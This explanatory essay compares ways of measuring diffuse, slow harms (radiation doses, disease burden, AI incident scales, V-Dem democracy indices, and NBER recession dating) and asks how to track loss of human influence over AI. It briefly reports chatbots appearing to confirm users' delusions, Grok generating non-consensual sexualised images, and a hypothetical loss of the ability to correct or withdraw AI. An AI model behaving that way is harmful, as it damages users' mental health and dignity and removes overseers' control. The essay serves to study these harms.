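Radiation researchers describe a population's exposure by its collective dose, the number of people multiplied by their average dose. They have argued for decades about what level is safe. Under the linear no-threshold model, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose and no dose is completely safe, so a given collective dose predicts the same number of cancers whether 1,000 people share it or a million do.

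The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates that receiving 100 millirem a year, the legal limit for the public, would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20% to 20.35% (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). Nuclear plant operators currently aim to keep doses from wastewater at or below 3 millirem a year, and a proposed rule would require action only at 25. If 100,000 people received 25 millirem a year instead of 3, scaling the commission's estimate in proportion to dose would predict 77 more cancer deaths over their lifetimes. About 20,000 of them would die of cancer anyway, and chance alone could easily move that number by 100 or more, so counting deaths could not confirm or refute the prediction.

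In May 2025, an executive order by President Trump called the linear model "flawed". The NRC kept the model, saying that no alternative had enough scientific support, but proposed dropping the separate duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reported in July that the NRC expected to finish the change within months. The health physicist Emily Caffrey told Pappas that operators had pushed doses as low as possible and forgotten the word "reasonably". Other researchers expect doses to rise gradually without the duty.

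The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, accepts the linear model for setting limits but advises against using collective dose to predict deaths when tiny doses are spread over huge populations. The model may be reasonable as a precaution without being a good way to estimate a death toll.

For AI, the question is whether ten minutes a day with a chatbot does a tenth as much harm as 100 minutes. If it does, light users could account for much of the total harm because there are so many of them. If only heavy use does harm, light users add nothing to it. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) suggests a third possibility, that moderate use is good for people and extreme use is bad. Multiplying average use by the number of users would then count the benefits of moderate use as harm.

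### An estimate for a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and 1% of them, or 12 million people, become mildly distressed for three months because of it. With a disability weight of 0.02, the burden is

$$12{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.25 = 60{,}000 \text{ DALYs}$$

A loss of 60,000 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) is as much healthy life as 1,500 people would lose by dying 40 years early, but it is only 0.03% of the roughly 200 million DALYs that Plass and colleagues report for smoking worldwide in 2019.

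All of the inputs are invented, and the company would know only the number of users with any confidence. This table changes one of the other inputs at a time:

| Input | Starting value | Lower value | DALYs | Higher value | DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users affected | 1% | 0.1% | 6,000 | 5% | 300,000 |
| Duration | 3 months | 1 month | 20,000 | 1 year | 240,000 |
| Disability weight | 0.02 | 0.005 | 15,000 | 0.1 | 300,000 |
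| Share of cases caused by the chatbot | 100% | 10% | 6,000 | 100% | 60,000 |

The estimated burden ranges from 50 DALYs, using all the lower values, to 6 million, using all the higher ones. The calculation is useful mainly for deciding what to study. Here, a survey that narrowed the estimate of the share of users affected would help much more than a better count of users.

### Did AI cause the harm?

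Data for a rough estimate of this kind already exist. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people in spring 2025. Of the 10.3% who used AI daily, 32.0% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, the odds of such symptoms were 29% higher for daily users, a relative risk of about 1.2.

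The formula then attributes about 2% of cases to daily AI use. That would be roughly 1.4 million US adults and, at the weight for mild depression, about 200,000 DALYs a year. It is easy to mistake 1.29 for a relative risk, which would raise the fraction to almost 3%. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* points out that the formula is guaranteed to be valid only if exposed and unexposed people don't differ in other ways that affect their risk.

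The bigger problem is that the true figure could be zero. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit equally well with depressed people turning to AI more often. Why people use AI also seems to matter. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no link between overall AI use and depressive symptoms. Students who used AI to search for information had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for companionship had slightly more.

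Individual reports can't settle the question either. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts from people who said chatbots had harmed their mental health or that of someone close to them. Many described delusions that the chatbot seemed to confirm. The study treats the accounts as an early warning, not as evidence of how common such harm is or what caused it, because the participants came forward to report harm.

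Even a perfect comparison of users with non-users could miss part of the burden. Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure, such as talking to a chatbot, from ambient exposure, such as having an algorithm choose your news or process your insurance claim. People who never use AI still have ambient exposure. Suppose ambient exposure raised everyone's risk of depression by 10% and daily use multiplied that risk by a further 1.2. AI would then account for about 11% of cases, but comparing daily users with everyone else would still give an estimate of 2%.

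The population attributable fraction also depends on what would replace the exposure. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that the fraction has no clear meaning until researchers name the intervention that would remove the risk. For example, if a chatbot closed, some of its lonely users might call a friend and others might join a forum that made them feel worse.

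### Scales for the severity of AI harms

Most attempts to score AI harms rate one incident at a time. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the cases in the AI Incident Database. The tracker has 13 categories of harm, including physical, financial, psychological and epistemic harm, and five levels of severity from negligible to catastrophic. MIT acknowledges that the scale misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses.

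*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot-checks that an earlier version of the classification tool rated about 20% of incidents one or two points higher or lower than a human did. MIT now says the tool agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake even if they were all correct, because the levels only rank harms. Suppose one country has ten incidents at level 2 and another has four at level 4. Adding the levels gives 20 and 16, so the first country looks worse. But if each level is ten times as bad as the one below it, the second country's harm is 40 times as large as the first's. Mylius also doesn't claim that a level 3 in one category is as bad as a level 3 in another.

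In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) try to avoid this problem. They used the MIT ratings of 1,498 incidents to calculate how unevenly the incidents were spread over the severity levels, with a measure related to the Gini index, which economists use for inequality. Environmental harm scored highest, at 0.461, and they suggest that high-scoring categories may deserve closer examination.

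But an index like this is high whenever the ratings cluster at any one level, including the lowest. If every incident had the lowest rating for environmental harm, the formula would give 0.462. Environmental harm therefore seems to top the list because almost no incident caused any. MIT once reported that only one incident had scored above negligible for direct environmental damage. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't mean greater severity, and their separate one-dimensional score puts environmental harm last.

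*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules for reporting incidents catch harm that is small in each case. The test cases included the chatbot Grok, which produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented, and OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Judged by the numerical descriptions in a five-level scale, both cases reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and the scale had no rule for combining categories. Under Gomez and colleagues' own framework, both cases qualified for escalation only when related incidents were grouped and judged as one. European rules already require banks to group computer failures in this way when they share a cause.

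Other researchers ask experts to estimate total harm directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Assuming organisations and governments carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

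Thresholds like these put an implicit price on a life. If a million deaths and $100 billion are equally bad, a death counts as $100,000. California's SB 53 sets its thresholds at 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion, which implies $20 million per victim, 200 times as much. Neither group set out to price lives, but anyone who added deaths and financial losses together would have to choose a price.

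### Counting the same harm twice

The 18 risks can't simply be added either, because they can overlap. If they were separate, a 10% chance for each would mean an expected 1.8 catastrophes by 2030. But one war could involve competition between developers, AI-assisted weapons and the concentration of power, which are all on the list, and would then be counted three times.

Attributable fractions have the same problem. If an asthma attack needs both dust and smoke, removing either would prevent it, so researchers would attribute it fully to each. Plass and colleagues report 831 million DALYs from behavioural risks such as smoking in 2019, 463 million from metabolic risks such as high blood pressure, and 397 million from environmental and occupational risks. These add up to about two thirds of the world's total of roughly 2.5 billion DALYs, but all the risks combined account for only 48% because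 the categories overlap. For example, a poor diet can do its damage by raising blood pressure, so the same DALYs can count as both behavioural and metabolic.

Lists of AI harms can lead to similar errors. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) lists damage to a person's health as physical harm and damage to public health as societal harm. The distinction makes sense for describing harms, but adding up the list would count one sick person twice. A person who loses a job to AI and becomes depressed could likewise appear under both financial and psychological harm.

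Adding up harms separately can also underestimate the total. Bales (2025) argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* that harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth make each other worse, so their combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. For example, people who lose their savings to a scam may be less able to cope if they also can't find reliable advice.

### Benefits

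A burden of disease adds up only losses, which suits smoking better than AI. If the chatbot in the example also relieved other users of mild depression for three months, helping about one user in 725 would cancel the harm to one user in 100, because mild depression has a much higher weight than 0.02.

A net figure of zero would then hide 12 million people whom the chatbot had made worse off. The people who benefited can't transfer their gains to them, and a company could use the benefits as a reason not to fix the harm. Publishing total benefits and total harms separately avoids this. The US think tank SCSP lists benefits beside harms in its framework for assessing AI systems, but leaves users to choose the weights, so two assessors can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

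### Can many small harms outweigh a few deaths?

In the chatbot example, each affected person loses the equivalent of 1.8 healthy days. Measured in DALYs, their combined loss is exactly as bad as 1,500 early deaths, and many people would reject that. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a technician suffering painful electric shocks in a television station's transmitter room. Colleagues can free the technician at once only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Most people think they should interrupt it, however many viewers there are. Scanlon later wrote that the part of his book on adding up harms seemed to him the "least satisfactory" (Zhang, 2024, *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*).

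Refusing to add harms at all isn't attractive either, because numbers clearly matter when the harms are similar. Horton's *Partial aggregation in ethics* (2021) describes a common pair of intuitions. One is that we should save a large enough number of people from paralysis rather than one person from death. The other is that we should save one person from death rather than any number of people from a migraine. Partial aggregation tries to justify both by counting smaller harms against a larger one only if they are serious enough in comparison. Steuwer's *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals* defends such a view as a way of respecting everyone who has a claim to help.

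*Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) sets out Derek Parfit's objection that ignoring small harms can leave everyone worse off. Suppose we would rather give one person an extra year of life than give any number of others an extra minute each. If we make this choice a million times in a community of a million people, giving the year to a different person each time, everyone gains one year but gives up 999,999 minutes, which is about 1.9 years.

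The argument depends on people taking turns. That is realistic for some AI harms, because the same people use the same products every day, and someone who loses 1.8 days to each of 20 products has lost more than a month. It fails if the grave harm always falls on the same few, such as people prone to psychosis, because the others never risk it. Analysts should therefore add up the harm to each person before adding across people, and report both the total and how many people suffered each level of harm. Readers who don't accept full aggregation can then see how many deaths the total contains.

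### Losses that cannot be undone

Suppose AI causes the loss of 60,000 healthy years of life every year, and in the tenth year people lose the ability to change or withdraw the AI. The burden that year is still 60,000, and the running total rises from 540,000 to 600,000, just as it would have otherwise. Neither figure reflects the loss of control, even though it makes the tenth year the most important.

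Counting future harm in the year it becomes unavoidable would require a discount rate, because a loss with no end date adds up to infinity unless later years count for less. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, a permanent loss of 60,000 DALYs a year adds up to about 2 million, compared with about 6 million at 1%. The measured severity of the catastrophe would therefore depend on the discount rate, and no health data could show which rate is right.

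DALYs also leave out much of what people would lose, because they measure only health. Someone who is healthy and well fed but has no say in how society works adds no DALYs to the total. Researchers could invent a weight for lost influence, but AI medicine that saved enough healthy years would still make the net burden negative, even if people could never again refuse anything the AI system decided.

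Gomez and colleagues therefore make irreversibility a separate criterion from severity in their framework. They ask in turn whether anyone can contain the harm, restore control of the system, repair the technical damage and return society to its earlier state. A case can fail the last test even if the total loss of healthy years is close to zero.

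## Turning expert judgement into an index: how democratic decline is measured

Health statistics can't track a loss of influence, but political scientists have spent decades measuring something closer to it, the level of democracy in each country. Democracies can also decline without a dramatic event. A government may pack a court one year and buy out a critical newspaper the next, and still hold elections on time.

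The largest project that tracks democratic decline is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its dataset covers 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025, and more than 4,200 scholars and other experts have contributed. V-Dem's researchers combine the experts' ratings into a measure of how democratic a country is at a given time, then apply a fixed rule to that measure to date periods of decline.

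### From ratings to a score

V-Dem's staff can look up some of the inputs, such as the share of adults who have the legal right to vote. Other questions need judgement. One asks experts to rate from 0 to 4 how free and fair a national election was, considering everything before, during and after the vote. Five to ten experts usually answer each question for a country, and they often disagree, with a typical answer almost a point away from the average.

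A simple average would depend on who happened to answer. If a strict expert replaced a lenient one, the country's score would fall although nothing in the country had changed. V-Dem's measurement model therefore includes an estimate of how strict each expert is. In simplified form, the probability that an expert gives a rating of $k$ or lower is

$$P(\text{rating} \le k) = \Phi(\tau_k - \beta z)$$

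Here $z$ is the true quality of the election, which nobody can observe directly. The threshold $\tau_k$ marks where this expert switches from rating $k$ to the next one up, so a strict expert has higher thresholds. The number $\beta$ describes how closely the expert's ratings follow the truth, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose $z$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 1 for both experts. The lenient expert, whose threshold between a 2 and a 3 is 0, has a 69% chance of giving this election a 3 or a 4. The strict expert, whose threshold is 1, has a 31% chance.

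Statisticians fit the model to all the ratings at once to find the values of $z$, $\tau$ and $\beta$ that best explain them. This works only if the experts' assignments overlap. If only strict experts rated one country and only lenient experts rated another, nobody could tell a difference in strictness from a difference in democracy. An expert who rates both countries makes it possible to compare the two sets of ratings.

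Each question gets a best estimate with a range of uncertainty. V-Dem combines these estimates into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. The Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the government by courts and parliament, and equality before the law.

Researchers also use the data to sort countries into four categories: closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. But 13 of the democracies and 8 of the autocracies were so close to the dividing line that they could belong in the other group, so the true number of democracies could be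 anywhere from 74 to 95.

### When a fall counts as a decline

An index based on opinions moves a little every year, even in a stable country. V-Dem's Episodes of Regime Transformation data use a rule to separate real declines from this noise. Edgell, Maerz and colleagues (2020), in *Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook*, set it out for the Electoral Democracy Index:

- a fall of at least 0.01 in one year opens a possible episode of decline;
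- a total fall of at least 0.10 confirms the episode;
- the episode ends if the index rises by 0.03 in one year, rises by 0.10 over five years, or goes five years without another fall of at least 0.01.

Suppose a country's index falls from 0.80 to 0.69 over five years:

| Year | Index | Change | Total fall | Status at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | | | Stable |
| 1 | 0.79 | −0.01 | 0.01 | Possible episode |
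| 2 | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.03 | Possible episode |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.02 | 0.05 | Possible episode |
| 4 | 0.72 | −0.03 | 0.08 | Possible episode |
| 5 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.11 | Confirmed, with onset in year 1 |

In year 4, V-Dem would not list this country as declining, although its score had already fallen by 0.08. In year 5, V-Dem would list it and date the onset to year 1, the first year with a large enough fall. The recognition date is therefore four years after the onset date, plus the months it takes to collect and publish the ratings.

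The first fall in this example is exactly 0.01, which is enough under the codebook's wording. The summary in *Democracy Report 2026* requires a fall of more than 0.01 in a year and more than 0.1 in total. Under that wording, the episode would start only in year 2, and the country would still not be on the list in year 5 because its total fall would be exactly 0.10. Real scores have more decimal places, so exact ties are rare, but a difference of a thousandth can delay recognition by a year or more.

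The end of a decline also becomes clear only later. V-Dem dropped the Comoros from its list in the 2026 report because the country's index had gone five years without a further fall. In the data, the decline now ends in 2020.

The rule would take ten years to confirm a steady fall of 0.01 a year, and it would never count a steady fall of 0.009 a year as an episode, even if the index dropped from 0.80 to 0.62 over 20 years. It protects against false alarms but misses a slow, even decline, which is the course Kulveit and colleagues expect for human influence.

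In *Episodes of regime transformation*, Maerz, Edgell and colleagues chose these numbers by checking candidate rules against the histories of real countries. No theory of democracy implies them. They wanted to catch meaningful changes early without letting episodes of decline and improvement overlap. The five-year limit matches a typical electoral cycle. In 2025, the documentation for *get_eps*, the V-Dem Institute software that finds the episodes, listed the same thresholds. Users can change any of the settings to see which episodes appear or vanish.

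### Dating the end of a democracy

A democracy that breaks down crosses from one category into another, which sounds like an event with a date. But a country near the border might cross it for a year because of noise in the ratings. Edgell and colleagues therefore count a breakdown only if a democracy meets one of three conditions:

- it becomes a closed autocracy;
- it becomes an electoral autocracy and then holds a national election under those conditions;
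- it becomes an electoral autocracy and stays one for five years.

Researchers then generally date the new regime from the year the country crossed the border, even if the confirming election came later. If a country has crossed recently and neither condition for electoral autocracies has been met, they treat it as still democratic. Zambia's scores, for example, put it among the electoral autocracies in 2025, but it hasn't held an election since crossing the border, so V-Dem still counts it as a country recovering from an earlier decline.

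Once breakdowns have dates, researchers can count them, as in the benefit office example. Maerz and colleagues found 84 declines in democracies between 1900 and 2019 with a known outcome, and 65 of them (77%) ended in breakdown. The 84 include only declines that reached the threshold, so a country whose index dipped by 0.06 and recovered isn't counted. The 77% is therefore not the chance that a democracy will collapse once its index starts to fall.

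Datasets don't always agree on whether a democracy broke down. Maerz and colleagues compared their 65 breakdowns with three older datasets that divide countries into democracies and autocracies. These recorded a breakdown in 30, 26 and 11 of the same episodes, although the last covers only 1946 to 2008. In the episode data, Turkey's latest decline began in 2007 and its democracy broke down in 2014, so an analyst who waited for the breakdown would have missed seven years of change.

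### The 2026 findings

Nord and colleagues list 44 countries in decline in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. The count has fallen from a peak of 50 in 2021, but they give three reasons not to conclude that the worst is over. First, the list changes quickly. Eleven countries left it in the 2026 report, so the wave of decline has affected more countries than the 44 now listed. Second, some countries, such as Russia and Türkiye, left the list because they had become stable autocracies with little democracy left to lose. Third, more countries may be added to the list for 2025 once their small declines add up.

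Ten countries joined the list in the 2026 report, including Cambodia and Croatia. Cambodia's index had been falling by small amounts since 2016, and Croatia's first recorded fall was in 2013. Both declines were therefore recognised at least ten years after their onset.

The United States also joined, for a different reason. Its Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to about 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. Only six one-year drops anywhere since 2000 have been larger than the 2025 drop of 0.18, or 24%. Five of them followed military coups, and the sixth followed the Tunisian president's seizure of extra powers. The biggest cause of the US drop was a fall in the score for how well Congress checks the president, from 0.86 to 0.61.

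V-Dem also moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. This claim is weaker than the claim about the fall, because the report labels the country "ED+", meaning that it could still belong in the higher category given the uncertainty in the data. A reader who saw only the category might think the country had changed less than it did, or that its new status was more certain than it is.

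Experts rate elections only in years when they take place, so the American scores for 2025 still use ratings of the 2024 vote. This limits how far the index could fall in 2025, and any change in how the country runs its elections would not appear until experts rate the 2026 midterms.

V-Dem recruits more experts every year and recalculates the whole dataset, so past scores can change too. Maerz and colleagues, using data up to 2019, dated the onset of India's decline to 2002. The 2026 report dates it to 2009. Nord and colleagues regard such revisions as a sign of better data, and they are probably right, but anyone who cites an onset date should also say which version of the data it comes from.

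The size of the global decline depends on how researchers average countries. If every country counts equally, the world is back to its 1995 level of democracy. If countries are weighted by population, it is back to its 1978 level, largely because of India. Neither average is the correct one, because the first describes the typical country and the second the typical person.

### Whether the countries changed or the raters did

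*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2023) examined whether the global decline also appears in indicators that need little judgement. It found little sign of one over the previous decade. Ruling parties lost elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s, and the winners' share of the vote had, if anything, shrunk. Constitutional limits on leaders were stable, and leaders evaded term limits no more often than before. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were being killed.

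They offered two explanations, which could both be partly true. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that these indicators miss. Or the experts may have become stricter, perhaps because of the many news stories about democracy in danger. Such a gradual change in raters' standards is called coder drift.

V-Dem's measurement model can correct for an expert who is always strict, but it assumes that each expert's strictness stays the same over time. In the earlier example, the lenient expert had a 69% chance of giving the election a 3 or a 4. That chance drops to 50% if the election's true quality falls by 0.5, but also if its quality stays the same and the expert's threshold rises by 0.5. When all the experts drift together, statisticians can't distinguish the two cases using only the ratings.

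Several researchers replied that Little and Meng had measured too narrow a part of democracy. *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Freedom House's reply, attributes the difference in results to civil liberties, which have deteriorated in the organisation's own ratings. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a reply by V-Dem researchers, argues that the answer depends heavily on how researchers define and measure democracy. A guide from the research network Democratic Erosion (2025) explains that judgement leaves more room for bias, while objective data can miss aspects of democracy that are hard to measure.

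Election data can miss democratic decline. In the United States in 2025, the ratings of elections were stable while the rating of Congress's power over the president fell by more than a quarter. But Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, reasonably ask why leaders around the world aren't staying in power longer if they have weakened people's rights. Voters may be punishing them for it, in which case the attempts to erode democracy are real but often fail.

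Other replies tested the raters. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) compared American political scientists who had been invited to rate for V-Dem with those who hadn't. The invited experts gave higher average ratings to 12 of 13 countries, so V-Dem doesn't seem to recruit pessimists. However, only 44 people in the survey had served as V-Dem raters. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison might not detect a whole profession becoming too pessimistic.

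V-Dem's own test is the most direct. In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A random half answered a question about this global trend first, while the other half started with questions about the country they knew best. If pessimism about the world affects judgements about a single country, the first group should have rated the trend in the country they knew best lower than the second group did.

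The gloomy question lowered democracy ratings by 4% of the scale, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 11% to a rise of 2%. For comparison, the experts also rated the trend in their country's restaurants. The gloomy question lowered those ratings by 8%, which was statistically significant. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep their judgement of democracy separate from their general mood. But the two estimates are too uncertain to show that the question affected democracy ratings less than restaurant ratings. A single survey question is also a much weaker influence than ten years of alarming news.

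Marquardt and colleagues then compared the experts' pessimism with the ratings the same experts had given V-Dem. They estimated that the pessimism in their sample would shift the average change in a rating by about 3% of the scale compared with neutral experts. They consider this minor, and for individual countries it is. Hungary's Liberal Democracy Index, for example, has fallen by 0.45 since 2009, far more than this shift could explain.

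A 3% bias matters more for the world as a whole, because the average country's index has fallen by only about 0.04 from its peak in 2012. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one describes single ratings and the other a combined index. The estimate may also exaggerate the bias, since experts might be pessimistic about the world because they have watched their own country decline. Still, a bias too small to matter for Hungary could account for a good part of the average decline across countries.

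Little and Meng now describe the differences between the trends as not especially dramatic. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable data to predict the scores experts would give, and found a slight decline that was well within the margin of error. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, the philosopher Crasnow (2025) argues that the idea of objectivity behind the dispute doesn't suit concepts like democracy, and proposes judging such measures by their coherence. That seems sensible when several measures agree, but it is less help in finding out why they disagree, as these did.

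### What an index of human influence could copy

Researchers who wanted to track human influence over AI could start by asking experts specific questions, as V-Dem does. Few experts could say how much influence people have in a country, but more might agree on whether a minister could switch off the AI system that decides benefit claims and still get the claims decided. Five to ten experts could answer each question, and each could also rate a second country so that statisticians could estimate how strictly each expert rates.

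The dispute about democracy suggests keeping two sets of results, one of expert judgements and one of facts that anyone can check, such as whether a ministry passed its last drill in working without AI or has a contract that lets it change supplier. If the judgements fell while the facts stayed level, readers would know that either the experts' standards had shifted or the loss was happening where nobody had collected facts.

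Researchers could check whether experts' standards drift by asking every expert to rate the same written descriptions of invented ministries each year, much as they could with saved chatbot conversations. If the average rating of an unchanged description fell from 3.0 to 2.6 over five years, the experts' standards would have tightened by 0.4 points, and statisticians could correct for that. The correction would be imperfect, because experts may judge an invented ministry more calmly than one that has been in the news.

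V-Dem's rule for episodes would give such an index an onset date and a recognition date, but the rule would need a second trigger for slow declines. Researchers could also open an episode whenever the index was 0.10 below its highest past value, however slowly it got there. They would have to report the level of influence beside the number of countries in decline. Otherwise, a country whose people had already lost all their influence would no longer count as declining, and the lower count would look like an improvement.

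### What such an index would lack

Maerz and colleagues could check their thresholds against 680 episodes of democratic improvement and decline. There are no completed episodes for human influence and AI, so nobody could say whether a fall of 0.10 was serious or just noise. It would also be hard to find raters, since few people know how officials use AI inside the ministries of even one country, and the model needs some raters who know two countries.

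Experts could partly make up for the lack of history by rating human influence in past years, starting from, say, 1990. V-Dem's experts did the same for much of its data, which go back to 1789. Ratings for the years before modern AI would show how much the index moves for other reasons, which would help in choosing a threshold. But they couldn't show how often a loss of influence to AI becomes permanent, or how long that takes.

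Agreement about the ends of the scale is the hardest thing to replace when measuring AI catastrophes. In a 2022 survey reported by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, political scientists rated North Korea's democracy at 2 out of 100 and Canada's at 84, and the American public ranked the countries in almost the same order. People who disagree about India or the United States can still point to North Korea and Canada to explain what they mean by a low or a high score.

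No society has lost its influence to AI, so the bottom of the scale would have to rely on substitute cases. People under colonial rule, for example, had little say over their governments, but their rulers were human and depended on their labour. The top of the scale is also disputed, because some people think ordinary citizens had little influence long before AI.

Single organisations might provide better examples. Most people would agree that an office where officials decide every claim themselves belongs near the top, and one where nobody can change the AI system's decision belongs near the bottom. Those cases could anchor a scale for offices. On a scale for societies, a country at 0.4 would have less influence than one at 0.6, but nobody could say whether either was close to the point of no return.

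## Dating a decline afterwards: recessions

V-Dem's researchers collect judgements and apply a fixed rule to them, whereas the economists who date recessions in the United States start from official statistics and use their judgement to decide whether a downturn was bad enough to count. They haven't withdrawn a date in almost fifty years, but they usually announce each one many months late. Other economists have built faster methods, which are more prone to false alarms.

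### How a committee picks the month

Economists on the Business Cycle Dating Committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, date US recessions. US law doesn't define a recession, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), and the government publishes no dates of its own.

In the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, a recession is a large fall in economic activity that reaches most of the economy and goes on for more than a few months. The committee looks mainly at six monthly series:

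- people's income after inflation, leaving out government payments such as benefits;
- the number of jobs on employers' payrolls;
- the number of people who report in a household survey that they have work;
- consumer spending after inflation;
- sales by manufacturers and traders after inflation;
- industrial production.

The committee has no fixed formula for weighting the series, although it has relied most on the first two in recent decades, according to *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (Michaillat, 2025). It looks for the peak, the month in which activity was highest before the fall, and the trough, the month in which it was lowest. The recession begins in the month after the peak and ends in the month of the trough.

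The NBER's dating committee looks for a fall in economic activity that is deep, widespread and lasting, but an extreme result on one criterion can partly make up for a weak result on another. The 2020 downturn lasted only two months, from February to April, while unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8%. The committee counted it as a recession because the fall was so steep and affected so much of the economy. A six-month minimum would have excluded it.

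Journalists often use a simpler test, two quarters in a row of falling GDP. The committee rejects it, partly because two tiny falls would count as a recession. Revisions to GDP figures can also change the test's result, as they did twice for the 2001 recession. Figures published in January 2002 gave no clear sign of a recession the year before. By the end of 2002, the revised figures showed three falls in a row. After further revisions, the NBER now finds no two consecutive falls in that recession.

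### The peak of December 2007

The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement January 7, 2008* (2008), a note on the committee's methods, listed March 2001 as the most recent peak. The worst recession since the 1930s had just begun, but the committee could not have known that. It explained that it doesn't name a peak until activity has fallen far enough to count as a recession even if a recovery starts the next day.

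The committee named the peak almost eleven months later, in the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), and the data series still gave different dates. Household-survey employment had peaked in November 2007, payroll jobs and income in December, industrial production in January 2008 and sales in June. GDP was higher in the second quarter of 2008 than in late 2007. The committee chose December 2007 and described GDP as the only ambiguous evidence against a recession.

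Indicators of human influence would probably give onset dates much further apart than recession indicators do. Officials might lose the ability to decide claims without AI years before AI shaped most of a ministry's decisions, or years after. Any onset date would be one choice from a wide range, and a committee would have to publish the whole range for anyone to judge its choice.

### How long the announcements take

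The NBER lists how long the committee has taken since its creation in 1978:

| Peak | Announced | Months later | Trough | Announced | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | 5 | July 1980 | July 1981 | 12 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | 6 | November 1982 | July 1983 | 8 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | 9 | March 1991 | December 1992 | 21 |
| March 2001 | November 2001 | 8 | November 2001 | July 2003 | 20 |
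| December 2007 | December 2008 | 12 | June 2009 | September 2010 | 15 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | 4 | April 2020 | July 2021 | 15 |

The committee takes an average of about 7 months to announce a peak and 15 to announce a trough. By the time it announced the peaks of 1990 and 2020, those recessions were already over. Troughs probably take longer because the committee must make sure that a weak recovery is not just a pause in the same recession. It announced the July 1980 trough in July 1981, which it later identified as the next peak.

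The committee has not had to change any of these twelve dates, partly because it waits for statisticians to finish their work. On 4 December 2026, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) cut the estimate of jobs added in September from 60,000 to 3,000. The lack of changes doesn't prove that every date is right, because there is no independent measure of the true peak to check against, and a committee that values continuity has little reason to move a date by a month or two.

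### A quicker rule and its false alarm

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a much faster method in 2019, as a trigger for government stimulus in a downturn. It uses only the unemployment rate. Sahm, in *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, compares the average rate over the latest three months with the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months:

$$S_t = \bar{u}_t - \min(\bar{u}_{t-1}, \dots, \bar{u}_{t-12})$$

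Here $\bar{u}_t$ is the three-month average in month $t$. A value of 0.5 percentage points or more signals that a recession has started. The rule works because unemployment that has risen this much has usually kept rising. *Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) reports that the rule signalled the nine recessions between 1960 and 2020 an average of 2.1 months after they started. Since 1978, the committee has announced recessions an average of 6.3 months after they started, counting from the month after the peak.

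In July 2024, the indicator reached 0.53. Sahm doubted that a recession had begun, and the Congressional Research Service listed reasons for doubt at the time. GDP was growing, employers were still adding jobs, and about a third of the rise in unemployment came from people who had started looking for work, which can happen in a healthy economy. Whether the indicator crossed its threshold in July also depended on rounding. With unrounded unemployment rates, Michaillat and Saez calculated 0.49 for July, just under the threshold, and 0.54 for August, just over it.

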